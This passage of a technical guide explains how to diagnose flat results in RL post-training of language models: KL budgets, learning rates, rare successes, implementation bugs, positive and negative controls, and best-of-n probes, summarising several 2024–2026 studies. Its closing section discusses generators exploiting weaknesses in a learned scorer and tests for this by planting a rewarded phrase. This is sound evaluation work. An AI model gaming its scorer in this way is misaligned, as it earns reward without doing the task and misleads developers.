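or half a standard deviation. Longer training can't add to this, because a generator that moved further would lose more to the penalty than it gained in score. With β = 0.01, the same judge would allow a gain of about 0.25. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides on implementing reinforcement learning, gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for PPO, so two ordinary settings can differ tenfold in the gain they allow.

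The KL divergence can also serve as a budget, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the gain grows no faster than the square root of the KL divergence if the rewards have no heavy tails. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the explicit form

rise in mean score ≤ σ · √(2 · KL),

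where σ is the standard deviation if the scores are normally distributed. In the first section's far case, raising the mean logit from −4 to the threshold cost 8 nats. The bound shows that no other reward could do it for less.

A 50% pass rate requires less KL divergence if the failing explanations can stay as bad as they were. Giving the rare passing explanations half of the total probability takes 4.5 nats. With a pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.1, the optimal generator would have a pass rate of 41%. The KL penalty would therefore allow a large gain, but training would probably never find it, because the generator almost never samples a passing explanation.

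In Lambert's illustration of a healthy run, the KL divergence climbs gradually from 0 to between 2 and 5. Some programs sum the divergence over an output's tokens and others average it, but the budget calculation requires the sum. A total of 8 nats over a 200-token explanation averages 0.04 nats per token.

The measured divergence from the initial generator shows whether the penalty is the obstacle. For normally distributed scores, the divergence at the optimum is σ² / (2β²), which is 0.125 nats for the judge above. A run that has levelled off near 0.125 has moved about as far as the penalty allows, so lowering β should help. A run that has stopped at 0.001 did so for some other reason.

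This calculation assumes unnormalised rewards, as in RLOO. In GRPO, which normalises the rewards but not the penalty, a β of 0.1 restrains the generator only as much as 0.005 would here.

### Learning rate and number of updates

If the updates are too small, the generator will barely change even under a weak penalty. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate or less at every step. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 200 steps move a parameter by about 0.0002 at most. Lambert gives 0.000001 to 0.000005 as typical learning rates for PPO, so a short run can easily end before these small movements add up to a visible change.

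Rounding can erase small weight updates. Near 0.02, a common size for a weight, neighbouring values in the bfloat16 format are 0.00012 apart. An update of 0.000001 therefore leaves the weight unchanged, and repeated updates of that size don't accumulate unless the program also keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

Raising the learning rate to make the generator change more can damage it, as the web-agent study below illustrates. More steps or larger batches are safer. Lambert notes that gradients are far noisier in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, and cites work that attributes many PPO plateaus to noise that can be removed only by collecting more samples.

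Clipping is a less likely cause. If the program makes a single update per batch, the token probabilities haven't yet changed when it computes the loss, so clipping never takes effect.

### Outputs that the generator rarely writes

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often a good output has to appear before training reinforces it. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million scripted puzzle games. A familiar tool usually removes the obstacle (a key opens a chest, for example), but in some games the rule has changed and only another tool works. After the key fails twice, switching tools is more likely to succeed. They controlled how often the scripted games showed this switch, then ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for winning.

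When switching made up 1 in 23 of the games' decisions after two failures, the models learned it in 9 of 10 runs with groups of four. At 1 in 232 or rarer, they learned it in none of 90 runs. Training cut the models' small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

Most of the 210 runs learned to switch on either all nine test rules (53 runs) or none of them (138 runs). Near the boundary between these outcomes, two runs with the same settings could end differently, so a single flat run there is weak evidence about the method.

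The best predictor of learning the switch was the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch. If a single output succeeds with probability q, a group of N adds 1 − (1 − q)^N to this number. The chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 expected groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80.

In the far case, with a pass-or-fail reward and q = 0.00003, the 102,400 outputs of one of these runs would produce only about three groups with a pass. Reaching 35 would take 1.1 million outputs. This is only a rough guide, because the figure of 35 is specific to these games and to models of at most 85 million parameters.

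Several changes made success more likely:

- With four to eight times as many outputs, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before.
- With the number of outputs fixed, small groups beat large ones. Nine of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little.
- Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the successes from 1 to 10 of 10.
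- Continuing one run beat restarting. Splitting a run's budget into eight fresh starts cut the successes from 9 to 3 of 10.

Runs with a lower learning rate also needed two to three times as many successful groups, and runs with a strong KL penalty needed about one and a half times as many.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found a similar boundary in larger models. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B started out producing it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The two models differ in more than their starting rates, but models first trained to avoid the quotation also failed to learn it, and models first trained to produce it learned quickly.

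Clay and colleagues tie this limit to all-or-nothing rewards. They argue that a reward with accurate partial credit, such as one for how closely the text resembles the quotation, can teach a model to write something it would otherwise almost never write. A classifier's logit already gives partial credit, so training in the far case can improve the generator before any explanation passes, provided that small improvements lead towards good explanations.

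### Can training produce new strategies?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new strategies or only makes it use its existing ones more often. If it only changes how often the model uses existing strategies, a metric that depends on a new one would stay flat no matter how long training ran.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this with a model trained from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols in small steps. The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, writing out every step would exceed this limit, so the model had to combine steps. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest of five difficulty levels. After GRPO, it solved problems at those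 two levels within 16 attempts.

The gains came late. Combined steps started to become more common around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps only around 12,500. Supervised training on the model's own successful outputs improved faster at first but then levelled off. A developer who stopped early would have preferred supervised training, the worse method, and seen little change on the hardest problems.

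The result also held in a standard language model. When simplifying logical circuits, Qwen3-4B rarely solved problems that needed combined steps, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each.

These experiments are consistent with the count of successful groups. In the string task, 60% of the training problems could be solved with single steps, so the model could earn rewards from the start, and what it learned on those problems carried over to harder ones. However, models whose earlier training rarely showed several reductions in a row never reliably learned to combine them. Mixing easier prompts into training is therefore a sensible remedy when the hard ones earn no reward, but the model needs some relevant skills to begin with.

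Evidence from larger systems is harder to interpret. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent solved more questions in two attempts after training than its starting model had solved in sixteen. That is a large gain, but some of the apparently new solutions may have been ones the starting model could already find, though rarely. A model that solves a question on 1% of attempts has an 85% chance of failing all sixteen.

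### A web agent that did not improve

*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of a flat result. The agent, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, operated web pages in MiniWoB, a benchmark of short tasks such as choosing from a menu. The researchers first trained it on examples, then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. A program checked completion, so the study is evidence about the training set-up, not about learned scorers.

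The researchers varied the learning rate, KL weight, random seed, starting model and clipping across eighteen runs. The supervised agent completed 27 of 55 test episodes across 11 tasks, and no run was credibly better. The researchers then changed the tasks but kept the program and reward. From 119 tasks, they chose ten on which the agent succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than under greedy decoding, and the agent improved on those ten.

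| Learning rate | Success on the original tasks | Success on the ten chosen tasks (two seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.000003 | 52.7% | 32.0%, 38.0% |
| 0.000005 | 49.1% | 34.0%, 42.0% |
| 0.00001 | 33.3% | 14.0%, 38.0% |
| 0.00002 | 0.0% | – |

The best result on the original tasks was a gain of 3.6 points, with an interval from 0 to 10.9, so 55 episodes were too few to rule out a useful improvement. In larger tests of 275 episodes, four of the five strongest configurations were within 5 points of the supervised agent. The fifth had looked better, but six training runs with its settings averaged 49.7%.

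Larger groups, a different learning-rate schedule and a model with 8 billion parameters brought no credible gain either. When the agents read screenshots instead of text, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 63.6% to 72.7% in one run (p = 0.06), which leaves open whether the gain is real.

The ten chosen tasks show that the program could produce gains. The best of the six runs gained 22 points (interval 8 to 40), and the average gain was 13. Some of this may be luck, since the researchers picked the tasks partly for their low greedy scores. But runs with a learning rate of 0.000003 gained 12 and 18 points on these tasks. The same rate had produced almost no change on the original tasks, so small steps alone can't explain the flat result there.

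Gan, Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to headroom, which they define as sampled success minus greedy success. On the original tasks, sampled success was 32% to 38%, below the greedy success of 49%. They argue that GRPO trains the sampled behaviour, so it had nothing better than the greedy behaviour to move towards. They recommend measuring headroom before training and expecting little improvement if it isn't positive.

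The gap is easy to measure, but the explanation is incomplete. An agent that fails half its episodes still has things to learn, and on seven of the 11 tasks its success was between 20% and 80%. Many groups on those tasks probably contained both successes and failures, as GRPO requires. Sampled success might have risen from 35% towards 49% without changing the greedy metric, which is the decoding problem described earlier. The two task sets may also differ in ways other than headroom.

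The researchers also looked for the cause of the damage at high learning rates. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a layer's activations use. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the effective rank of a late layer fell from about 9 to 1, and 63% of episodes failed because the agent wrote invalid commands. The researchers then restored the original weights in one part of the network at a time. Restoring either the attention or the feed-forward layers raised success on the tasks of intermediate difficulty from 11% to about the supervised level of 37%. Restoring the embeddings, which had changed the most, had almost no effect.

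At 0.00002 the rank stayed high, but the agent's most likely next token differed from the original in every tested situation, and restoring any single part hardly helped. This analysis explains why large steps harmed the agent, but not why small ones failed to improve it.

A KL penalty prevented the harm. With β = 0.05 at the highest learning rate, the agent's outcome on each of the 55 episodes was the same as before training, although its weights had moved further than in any other run. A penalty can keep a generator's behaviour the same even when its parameters change a lot. The penalty doesn't explain the overall flat result, because runs without one didn't improve either.

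Gan, Cai and colleagues limit their conclusions to one benchmark and one family of models, and do not claim that reinforcement learning is useless for web agents in general. They consider the harm from high learning rates well established only for the 4-billion-parameter agent that reads text. In the larger model, rank no longer tracked performance and could collapse with little change in behaviour.

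### Training prompts unlike the test prompts

A generator can also learn its training prompts perfectly without improving on the test prompts. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem at a time. All three learned to solve their training problem on every attempt. Llama's accuracy on the MATH test rose from about 2% to 40% after training on one word problem, and Qwen's rose by up to 50 points, but OLMo's didn't improve.

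Gains this large from one problem probably come mostly from learning to finish and format an answer. If OLMo already did that, it had less to gain, but the experiments don't establish the reason. In the puzzle games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, by contrast, one model learned to switch tools for one rule even though it had never tried the other tool on that rule during training, probably because all the rules share one pattern.

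When a model trained on a very hard problem, one it initially solved less than 5% of the time, it still learned to solve it, but in about 400 rounds instead of 200. Its test accuracy rose at first and then fell below the starting level. Using GRPO's advantages instead of raw rewards prevented the drop in two of five Llama runs and three of five Qwen runs. Sampling four outputs per round instead of one halved the number of rounds Llama needed but doubled the total number of outputs, and test accuracy stayed about the same.

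A developer can detect this problem by also computing the evaluation metric on the training prompts. If the metric rises on those but not on the test prompts, the optimiser works, and the training set needs prompts more like the test prompts.

### Implementation faults

Lambert warns that the hardest bugs are silent mistakes in the program, not errors in the mathematics. The KL divergence helps locate them. If it stays at zero, the generator hasn't changed, and the fault is on the training side. If it has risen but the evaluation outputs look the same as before, the evaluation may be at fault.

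| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The evaluation loads the untrained weights | Compare the log-probability of one fixed text under both models |
| The program misreads scores, for example "8/10" as 10 | Print 20 raw judge replies beside the parsed scores |
| The program cuts the text before scoring | Decode what the scorer received and look for the last sentence |
| Training and test use different prompt templates | Compare the full token sequences for one prompt |
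| The reward lands on a padding token | Decode the token that carries the reward |
| The loss covers the prompt or padding | Decode the tokens that the loss includes |
| The program reuses old log-probabilities as current ones | Check that the probability ratio differs from 1 after a second update on the same batch |
| Rounding erases the updates | Count the parameters that differ between two checkpoints |
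| The program doesn't subtract a baseline | Check that the advantages in each group average zero |

The first check needs to compare log-probabilities as well as verdicts, because a model whose weights have changed can still get the same result on every episode, as the web agent with the KL penalty did. Log-probabilities that match to the last digit are much stronger evidence that the evaluation loaded the old model. If training updated only a small set of added parameters, the evaluation has to load them along with the base model.

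Parsing errors often produce ties. If the program scores every unreadable reply as 0, a change in the judge's reply format gives whole groups the same score. When the reward is stuck at zero, Verma recommends first checking the spread within groups, the code that extracts answers and any reward for formatting. If the reward is above zero but the solve rate is flat, Verma first asks whether the generator can reach a solution at all.

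A missing baseline matters most when all the scores are negative. Hu, Xie and colleagues replaced rewards of 1 and 0 with 0 and −1 and applied them directly to each output, without a baseline. Correct answers produced no update, wrong answers became less likely, and the models failed to learn even their one training problem. In the far case nearly every logit is negative, so training without a baseline would make almost everything the generator writes less likely, including its best explanations.

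## Which tests tell the causes apart?

Different causes can produce the same flat metric, so a developer needs tests whose results differ by cause. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. This order assumes the earlier power calculation showed that the evaluation could detect a worthwhile gain.

1. Compare the generator's outputs before and after training.
2. Plot the scores within each prompt.
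3. Run best-of-n with the scorer on the untrained generator.
4. Rescore the outputs with a separate evaluator.
5. Relabel a small sample.
6. Train on a trivial reward, such as length.
7. Train on random rewards.
8. Vary β and the learning rate.

The first five need no further training. If expert labels cost more than a short training run, relabelling can come later.

### Comparing outputs before and after training

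The developer runs the original and trained generators on the same 200 or so prompts, computes the KL divergence between them, and reads some outputs side by side. A divergence near zero suggests tied scores or a problem with the training set-up. A clear divergence means that the generator changed in a way the metric did not capture.

Gains and losses on different prompts can also cancel. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) sorts prompts into four cases at equal sampling budgets: both models find a correct answer, only the untrained model does, only the trained model does, or neither does. If each model solves many prompts that the other doesn't, this suggests that training changed which prompts the generator can handle.

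Two batches can also differ by chance in whether they contain a pass. If each output passes with probability 0.1, a batch of 16 contains at least one pass 81% of the time, so two batches from the same generator disagree on 30% of such prompts. Comparing two batches from the untrained generator shows how much disagreement to expect without training.

### Plotting scores within prompts

A useful plot has one column per prompt, with a point for each output's score and a line at the threshold. It should show the unrounded score as well as the reward, since rounding or a pass-or-fail verdict can hide differences that the scorer detects. The plot also shows near-ties, which the Advantage Collapse Rate misses. Colouring the points by length can reveal a length bias.

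To see how much of the spread is noise, the developer can have a judge grade each output twice. A classifier returns the same score both times, so the developer can instead change an irrelevant detail, such as a name in the explanation, and see how far the score moves.

When the reward has several components, each needs its own plot. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a formatting reward reaches its maximum early and stops providing any signal while other components are still changing.

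### Best-of-n on the untrained generator

Best-of-n tests whether the scorer can select better outputs from those the generator already produces. The highest-scoring outputs show roughly what a modest amount of successful training would produce.

We can calculate how far selection moves the output distribution. Give each output a rank u, the share of the generator's outputs that score below it. The rank of a random output is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has density n · u^(n−1), so selection multiplies each output's probability by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the picks, and ln u averages −1/n over them, so

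KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 1.84 nats, slightly less than the final divergence in Lambert's illustration of a healthy run.

The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is in general only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. If a generator has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The assumption matters for pass-or-fail scores, because all passing outputs tie and best-of-n chooses among them at random.

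The table applies n = 16 to the running example.

| | Near case | Far case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit of a random explanation | −0.2 | −4 |
| Mean logit of the best of 16 | 1.6 | −2.2 |
| Prompts with at least one pass among 16 | 99.98% | 0.05% |
| KL, picking by logit | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| KL, picking by pass or fail | 0.87 | 0.001 |

When the threshold is near, a prompt's 16 explanations almost surely include one that passes, but when it is far, only about one prompt in 2,000 has a passing explanation. The mean logit rises by 1.8 in both cases, so a developer who checks it along with the passes can tell a distant threshold from a scorer that doesn't distinguish between explanations.

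A noisy judge can make best-of-n look successful when it isn't, because picking the highest grade favors outputs that were graded too high by chance. If the outputs are equally good and the grading error has a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 16 grades is still about 0.018 above average. Grading the selected outputs again and using only the new grades removes this bias.

### How far training can go beyond the probe

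Experiments on math problems support sampling the generator before training to predict how well it will do afterward. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik et al., 2025) applied supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of Llama models, accuracy before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variance in accuracy after it. Loss on held-out examples and pass@k for large k predicted the outcome better, raising R² by up to 0.5. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also found that models with higher pass@k before training generally had higher pass@k after it. The rewards in these experiments came from exact answer checks, so the evidence for learned scorers is indirect.

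Training could still succeed if best-of-n finds nothing, because it can repeat the selection from a better starting point. Suppose the far generator learned to imitate its best-of-16 picks perfectly while its logits kept a standard deviation of 1. Its mean logit would rise from −4 to −2.2 after one round, −0.5 after two, and 1.3 after three. About 32% of explanations would pass after two rounds, even though the original 16 samples almost never included a pass.

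Training seems to go beyond what sampling finds in some set-ups but not in others. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites work in which the untrained model overtook the trained one when both got many attempts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pass@32 fell when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, but rose when it came directly after pre-training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports gains even at 128 attempts. On the AIME25 mathematics competition, the gain shrank from 8.3 points with 8 attempts to 1.2 with 128, but on a set of coding problems it was still 5 points with 128 attempts.

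Best-of-n is therefore stronger evidence when it finds an improvement than when it finds none. If the samples the scorer picks are clearly better by the developer's own metric but training produced no gain, the training set-up is the most likely cause.

### Rescoring and relabelling

For each prompt, a separate evaluator can grade a random output and the output the scorer rates highest out of 16. If the evaluator's grades and the scorer's scores are normally distributed and have a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the best-of-16 outputs should average 0.48 standard deviations higher than the random ones. With 200 prompts, this difference is nearly five standard errors, so best-of-n sampling can reveal weak agreement between the scorer and the evaluator that a short training run might not.

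The evaluator can also compare each pick with a fresh output. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n beats a single output at most n/(n + 1) of the time by the scorer's own ranking, or 94% for n = 16. If a separate evaluator prefers the pick at a rate near 94%, it agrees closely with the scorer. A rate of 50% means the scorer's ranking does not predict the evaluator's preferences. Rescoring the trained generator's outputs then shows whether training achieved any of the available gain.

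When two models disagree, some human labels are needed to tell which one is wrong. The labelled sample should include both random and high-scoring outputs, and the labellers should not know the scores or which generator wrote each output. If the classifier rejects every explanation but labellers accept half of them, the classifier's threshold is too strict. If labellers accept few explanations and the classifier is roughly calibrated, the generator is writing poor explanations.

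When scores tie, two labellers can also help find the cause by separately choosing the better output in each of 100 tied pairs. If they agree on about 50 pairs, which is the chance rate, the outputs probably don't differ in any way that matters, and more varied outputs would help. If they agree on 75, the outputs do differ in a way the scorer doesn't detect, and a better scorer would help.

### Training on length

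A positive control is a run that should succeed if the training set-up works. The developer keeps the prompts, learning rate, β and number of steps the same and replaces the scorer with a program that rewards shorter outputs. Length is a good choice because almost every group contains outputs of different lengths, and von Csefalvay calls it the easiest property for a generator to exploit. Rewarding longer outputs would also work, but the token limit might cut them off.

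If length doesn't change, the set-up is faulty, however good or bad the scorer is. Measuring length with the usual evaluation program also tests whether that program loads the trained weights.

Success with the length reward proves less, because length may be much easier to change than the score. Under RLOO or PPO, part of the difference may come from scale, since token counts vary by dozens while a judge's scores may vary by hundredths. Rescaling the length reward to match the scorer's within-prompt standard deviation makes the comparison fairer, and GRPO does this automatically. A control closer to the real task gives stronger evidence. For example, the web agent improved on ten other tasks with the same program.

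### Training on random rewards

A negative control trains the generator on scores with no useful signal, to show how much the metric moves without one. The simplest version for a learned scorer is to shuffle the scores among the outputs in each group. This keeps the scores' spread and ties but removes any connection between score and text.

If rewards are random, no generator earns more than any other on average, so the expected policy gradient is exactly zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used this to test four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. With RLOO, performance stayed flat under random rewards and improved only under correct ones. The same was true of REBEL, which fits changes in the outputs' log-probabilities to differences in reward. With PPO and GRPO, performance changed even under random rewards. GRPO considerably improved the model with one random seed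 and made it worse with another.

Oertell and colleagues blame shortcuts in PPO and GRPO, such as clipping, that can make the average update differ from the true gradient. One rise and one fall could also be random drift, so they ran a simpler test in which a program chose between two equally good options. Training with GRPO made the program favor whichever option was more likely at the start, while training with a plain policy gradient did not.

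Clipping could produce such a preference because its limit is proportional. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 in one round, but a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains of Qwen2.5-Math models to this kind of bias, which amplified their existing tendency to write solutions in the style of computer code. In those models, that style is correlated with correct answers. The clipping bias should disappear when the program makes only one update per batch.

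Other researchers dispute how much clipping explains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal, and find that clipping mainly makes outputs less varied. They argue instead that accurate models suffer less from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers that those rewards could reinforce. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also finds that random and other uninformative rewards can help a model that is already strong at the task, even if it hasn't seen the test problems.

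Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that the starting model matters too. They trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of main pre-training and one from slightly later, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, the average gain over 16 runs was 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. When the later checkpoint had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The accuracy of the responses cannot explain the difference between the checkpoints, because both trained on the same responses each time.

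Individual runs varied widely around these averages. In the group that gained 4.5 points on average, one run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The result of a single negative control would therefore have depended heavily on which run the developer happened to get. A developer needs several shuffled runs, whose spread gives a standard for judging the real run.

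The prompt also affects the control's result. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a later checkpoint on random rewards, with 32 runs per condition. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Shuffled runs should therefore use exactly the same prompts as the real run.

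The difference between the gain from the real reward and the gain from a control reward measures how much depends on what the real reward scores. Random rewards produced most of the gain in the Qwen experiment described earlier. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box gained 19.8 points on MATH-500, compared with 24.6 for rewarding correct answers, so only 4.8 points depended on rewarding the right answers.

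### Varying β and the learning rate

If the KL penalty is constraining the generator too much, lowering β should increase both the divergence and the metric. If the steps are too small, a higher learning rate or a longer run should do the same. Changing one setting at a time is more informative than changing both, and a threefold increase in the learning rate is safer than a tenfold one because high rates damaged the web agent.

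*On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying the rewards by ten changes almost nothing when β is zero and the optimiser is AdamW, a common version of Adam. AdamW divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels the factor of ten, so larger rewards barely strengthen a weak signal. With a KL penalty, larger rewards do matter, because they have the same effect as dividing β by ten.

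The optimiser's stability constant can prevent the cancellation when gradients are very small. PyTorch sets this constant to 10⁻⁸ by default, but some reinforcement learning programs use 10⁻⁵.

### The policy loss as a monitor

In GRPO, the loss is a poor measure of progress, although developers used to supervised learning expect it to fall. The loss's reward term averages each output's advantage multiplied by a probability ratio. This ratio is the output's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the reward term equals the average advantage, which is zero because the advantages in each group sum to zero.

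The four explanations from the first section have advantages of −1.35, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.35. These sum to zero regardless of how good the explanations are or whether the generator is improving. The gradient is not zero, because each ratio changes in its own direction when the parameters move. The displayed loss contains only the KL penalty, so a rising loss may mean only that the generator has begun to move away from its starting point.

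Some versions of GRPO don't divide by output length. Fontana and colleagues show that the loss in these versions depends on whether the better outputs are longer. If the four explanations have 100, 120, 140 and 160 tokens, the sum of advantage times length is 89. Reversing the order of the lengths changes the sum to −89, even though the scores are the same. In later updates on the same batch, the ratios differ from 1, and the loss mostly reflects how far the generator has moved since sampling.

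Von Csefalvay recommends watching the within-group standard deviation of the reward instead. It shows whether the generator has anything to learn from, but a healthy value doesn't prove that the generator is learning. To check that, the developer needs both the raw score on a fixed set of prompts and the KL divergence.

### What each cause predicts

The table assumes that the reward is the score itself and that only one cause is present.

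| Test | Scores tie | Scores are noise | Threshold out of reach | Biased training labels | Set-up holds the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs before and after | Almost the same | Different, with no clear direction | Different and higher-scoring | More of a favoured feature | Almost the same |
| Scores within prompts | No spread | Spread no wider than between repeated grades | Real spread, all below the threshold | Real spread that follows length or tone | Real spread |
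| Best-of-16, graded again | No rise | No rise | Score rises, pass rate doesn't | Score rises | Score and metric rise |
| Separate evaluator | No gain for the picks | No gain for the picks | Picks gain, if it gives graded scores | Little gain, unless it shares the bias | Picks gain, trained outputs don't |
| New labels | May differ where scores tie | Unrelated to scores | Confirm that most outputs are poor | Conflict with the old labels in a pattern | Agree with scores |
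| Length reward | Length changes | Length changes | Length changes | Length changes | Length may not change |
| Shuffled rewards | Same as the real run | Same as the real run | Mean score rises less than in the real run | Favoured feature grows less | Same as the real run |
| Lower β or higher learning rate | No gain | More drift | Mean score rises, passes may follow | More of the feature, little more quality | Metric rises |

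If the reward is the pass-or-fail verdict and the generator's outputs can't reach the threshold, they all get the same reward. The training tests then give the results in the "Scores tie" column, and only the underlying logits distinguish an unreachable threshold from tied scores.

These tests can't distinguish a scorer whose scores are too narrowly spread from a β that is too large, because the optimum depends only on the ratio of the scores to β. The distinction matters little in practice, since either widening the scores or lowering β would help.

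Relabeling a sample is also necessary to tell a misplaced threshold from a generator that produces poor outputs, and a biased scorer from a biased evaluator. If the new labels share the scorer's bias, none of the eight tests will reveal that bias.

It is hard to tell whether good outputs are very rare or the learning rate is too low, because more training may solve either problem. Raising the number of outputs per step, with the learning rate and number of steps fixed, gives some indication, but it also reduces the noise in each update.

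### A published diagnosis

Mendi and Bent (2026) used several of these tests on a flat result in *Why2Speak*. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads part of a group conversation, reasons about it and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding decisions that matched the labels, so there was no learned scorer. Macro-F1 was 0.536 before training and 0.520 after. A version with an extra reward for relying on its own reasoning reached 0.549. Both differences were within the variation between seeds.

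With the plain reward, the model's behaviour changed but its AUROC stayed at 0.64. It missed 40% of the moments when it should have spoken, down from 58%, but spoke in 33% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, up from 23%. The model had become more likely to speak, but no better at recognising when it should.

To test for undertraining, Mendi and Bent made the sampled outputs more varied and trained for longer. They estimate that this gave 5 to 10 times as much useful gradient, but performance levelled off at the same point. They attribute the failure to prompts on which the model is confidently wrong, where every sampled output makes the same decision and the group ties. Ties explain why those prompts would not improve, but it's less clear that they were the whole problem, because the extra gradient didn't help on the other prompts either. A more direct test would compare progress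 on prompts that tied at the start with progress on those that did not.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a developer trains the explanation generator with GRPO for 200 steps, with 64 prompts per step and groups of eight. The reward is 1 if the classifier passes an explanation and 0 otherwise. None of 500 held-out explanations passes before or after training. The true pass rate after training is therefore probably below 0.6%, which rules out a large gain.

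The developer first compares the two generators. Their log-probabilities for a fixed text differ slightly, so the evaluation loaded new weights, but the KL divergence between them is only 0.002 nats. The generator has hardly changed, which suggests tied scores or a fault in the set-up.

In the training log, 12,797 of the 12,800 groups tied with eight failures each. But the logits for the same explanations vary, with a within-prompt standard deviation of 1 around a mean of −4. Replacing names in the explanations barely changes their logits. The classifier therefore distinguishes the explanations consistently, and the pass-or-fail reward discards the distinction.

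Next, the developer runs best-of-16 on 200 prompts. The picks have a mean logit of −2.2, but none passes. A stronger judge prefers the pick to a random explanation on 150 of the 200 prompts (75%, interval 69% to 81%). The logit differences therefore reflect something that the stronger judge also favors.

The threshold might still be wrong, so a labeller checks 100 random explanations and 100 picks, and finds that 3 of the random ones and 10 of the picks are sound. Both counts are close to what the classifier's probabilities imply, so most of the explanations are poor, and lowering the threshold would only count poor explanations as sound.

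A 50-step run that rewards brevity cuts the average explanation from 200 tokens to 120, so the optimiser, the learning rate and the evaluation program work. The remaining cause is that the outputs score so far below the threshold that a pass-or-fail reward almost always gives them the same reward.

To confirm that the explanations score too far below the threshold, the developer trains again with the logit as the reward and changes nothing else. The mean logit rises from −4 to −2.5, while three runs with shuffled logits stay within 0.1 of −4. Only 3 of 500 explanations pass, but the generator is now learning. The distance to the threshold had caused the ties. The next step is to keep training on the logit and relabel some explanations during training, in case the classifier becomes unreliable as the explanations change.

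### Is an unmoved scorer hard to exploit?

A generator's failure to raise the score it was trained on does not show that the scorer is hard to exploit. The generator may have received too little useful reward to learn from. In the first run of the worked diagnosis, it received a useful reward in only three groups. The score would also stay the same if the scorer returned the same number for every text.

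The conclusion is worth considering only if two checks pass. The length control must succeed, which shows that the set-up can change the generator. Best-of-n must also raise the regraded score. If it doesn't, the generator had little reward to gain, and the run did not test the scorer.

The most direct control is to plant a weakness in the scorer. The developer adds a bonus to the score of any explanation that contains a chosen phrase, then checks whether training makes the phrase more common. If it doesn't, the generator's failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that the scorer has none.

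The phrase should be about as rare as the weaknesses the developer worries about. The run above sampled 102,400 explanations. If the figure of 35 successful groups from the puzzle games applied here, the run would have an even chance of learning a trick that appears in one explanation in 3,000. It would probably miss a trick that appears in one in 100,000, but a longer run or a person writing explanations by hand to fool the classifier might still find it.
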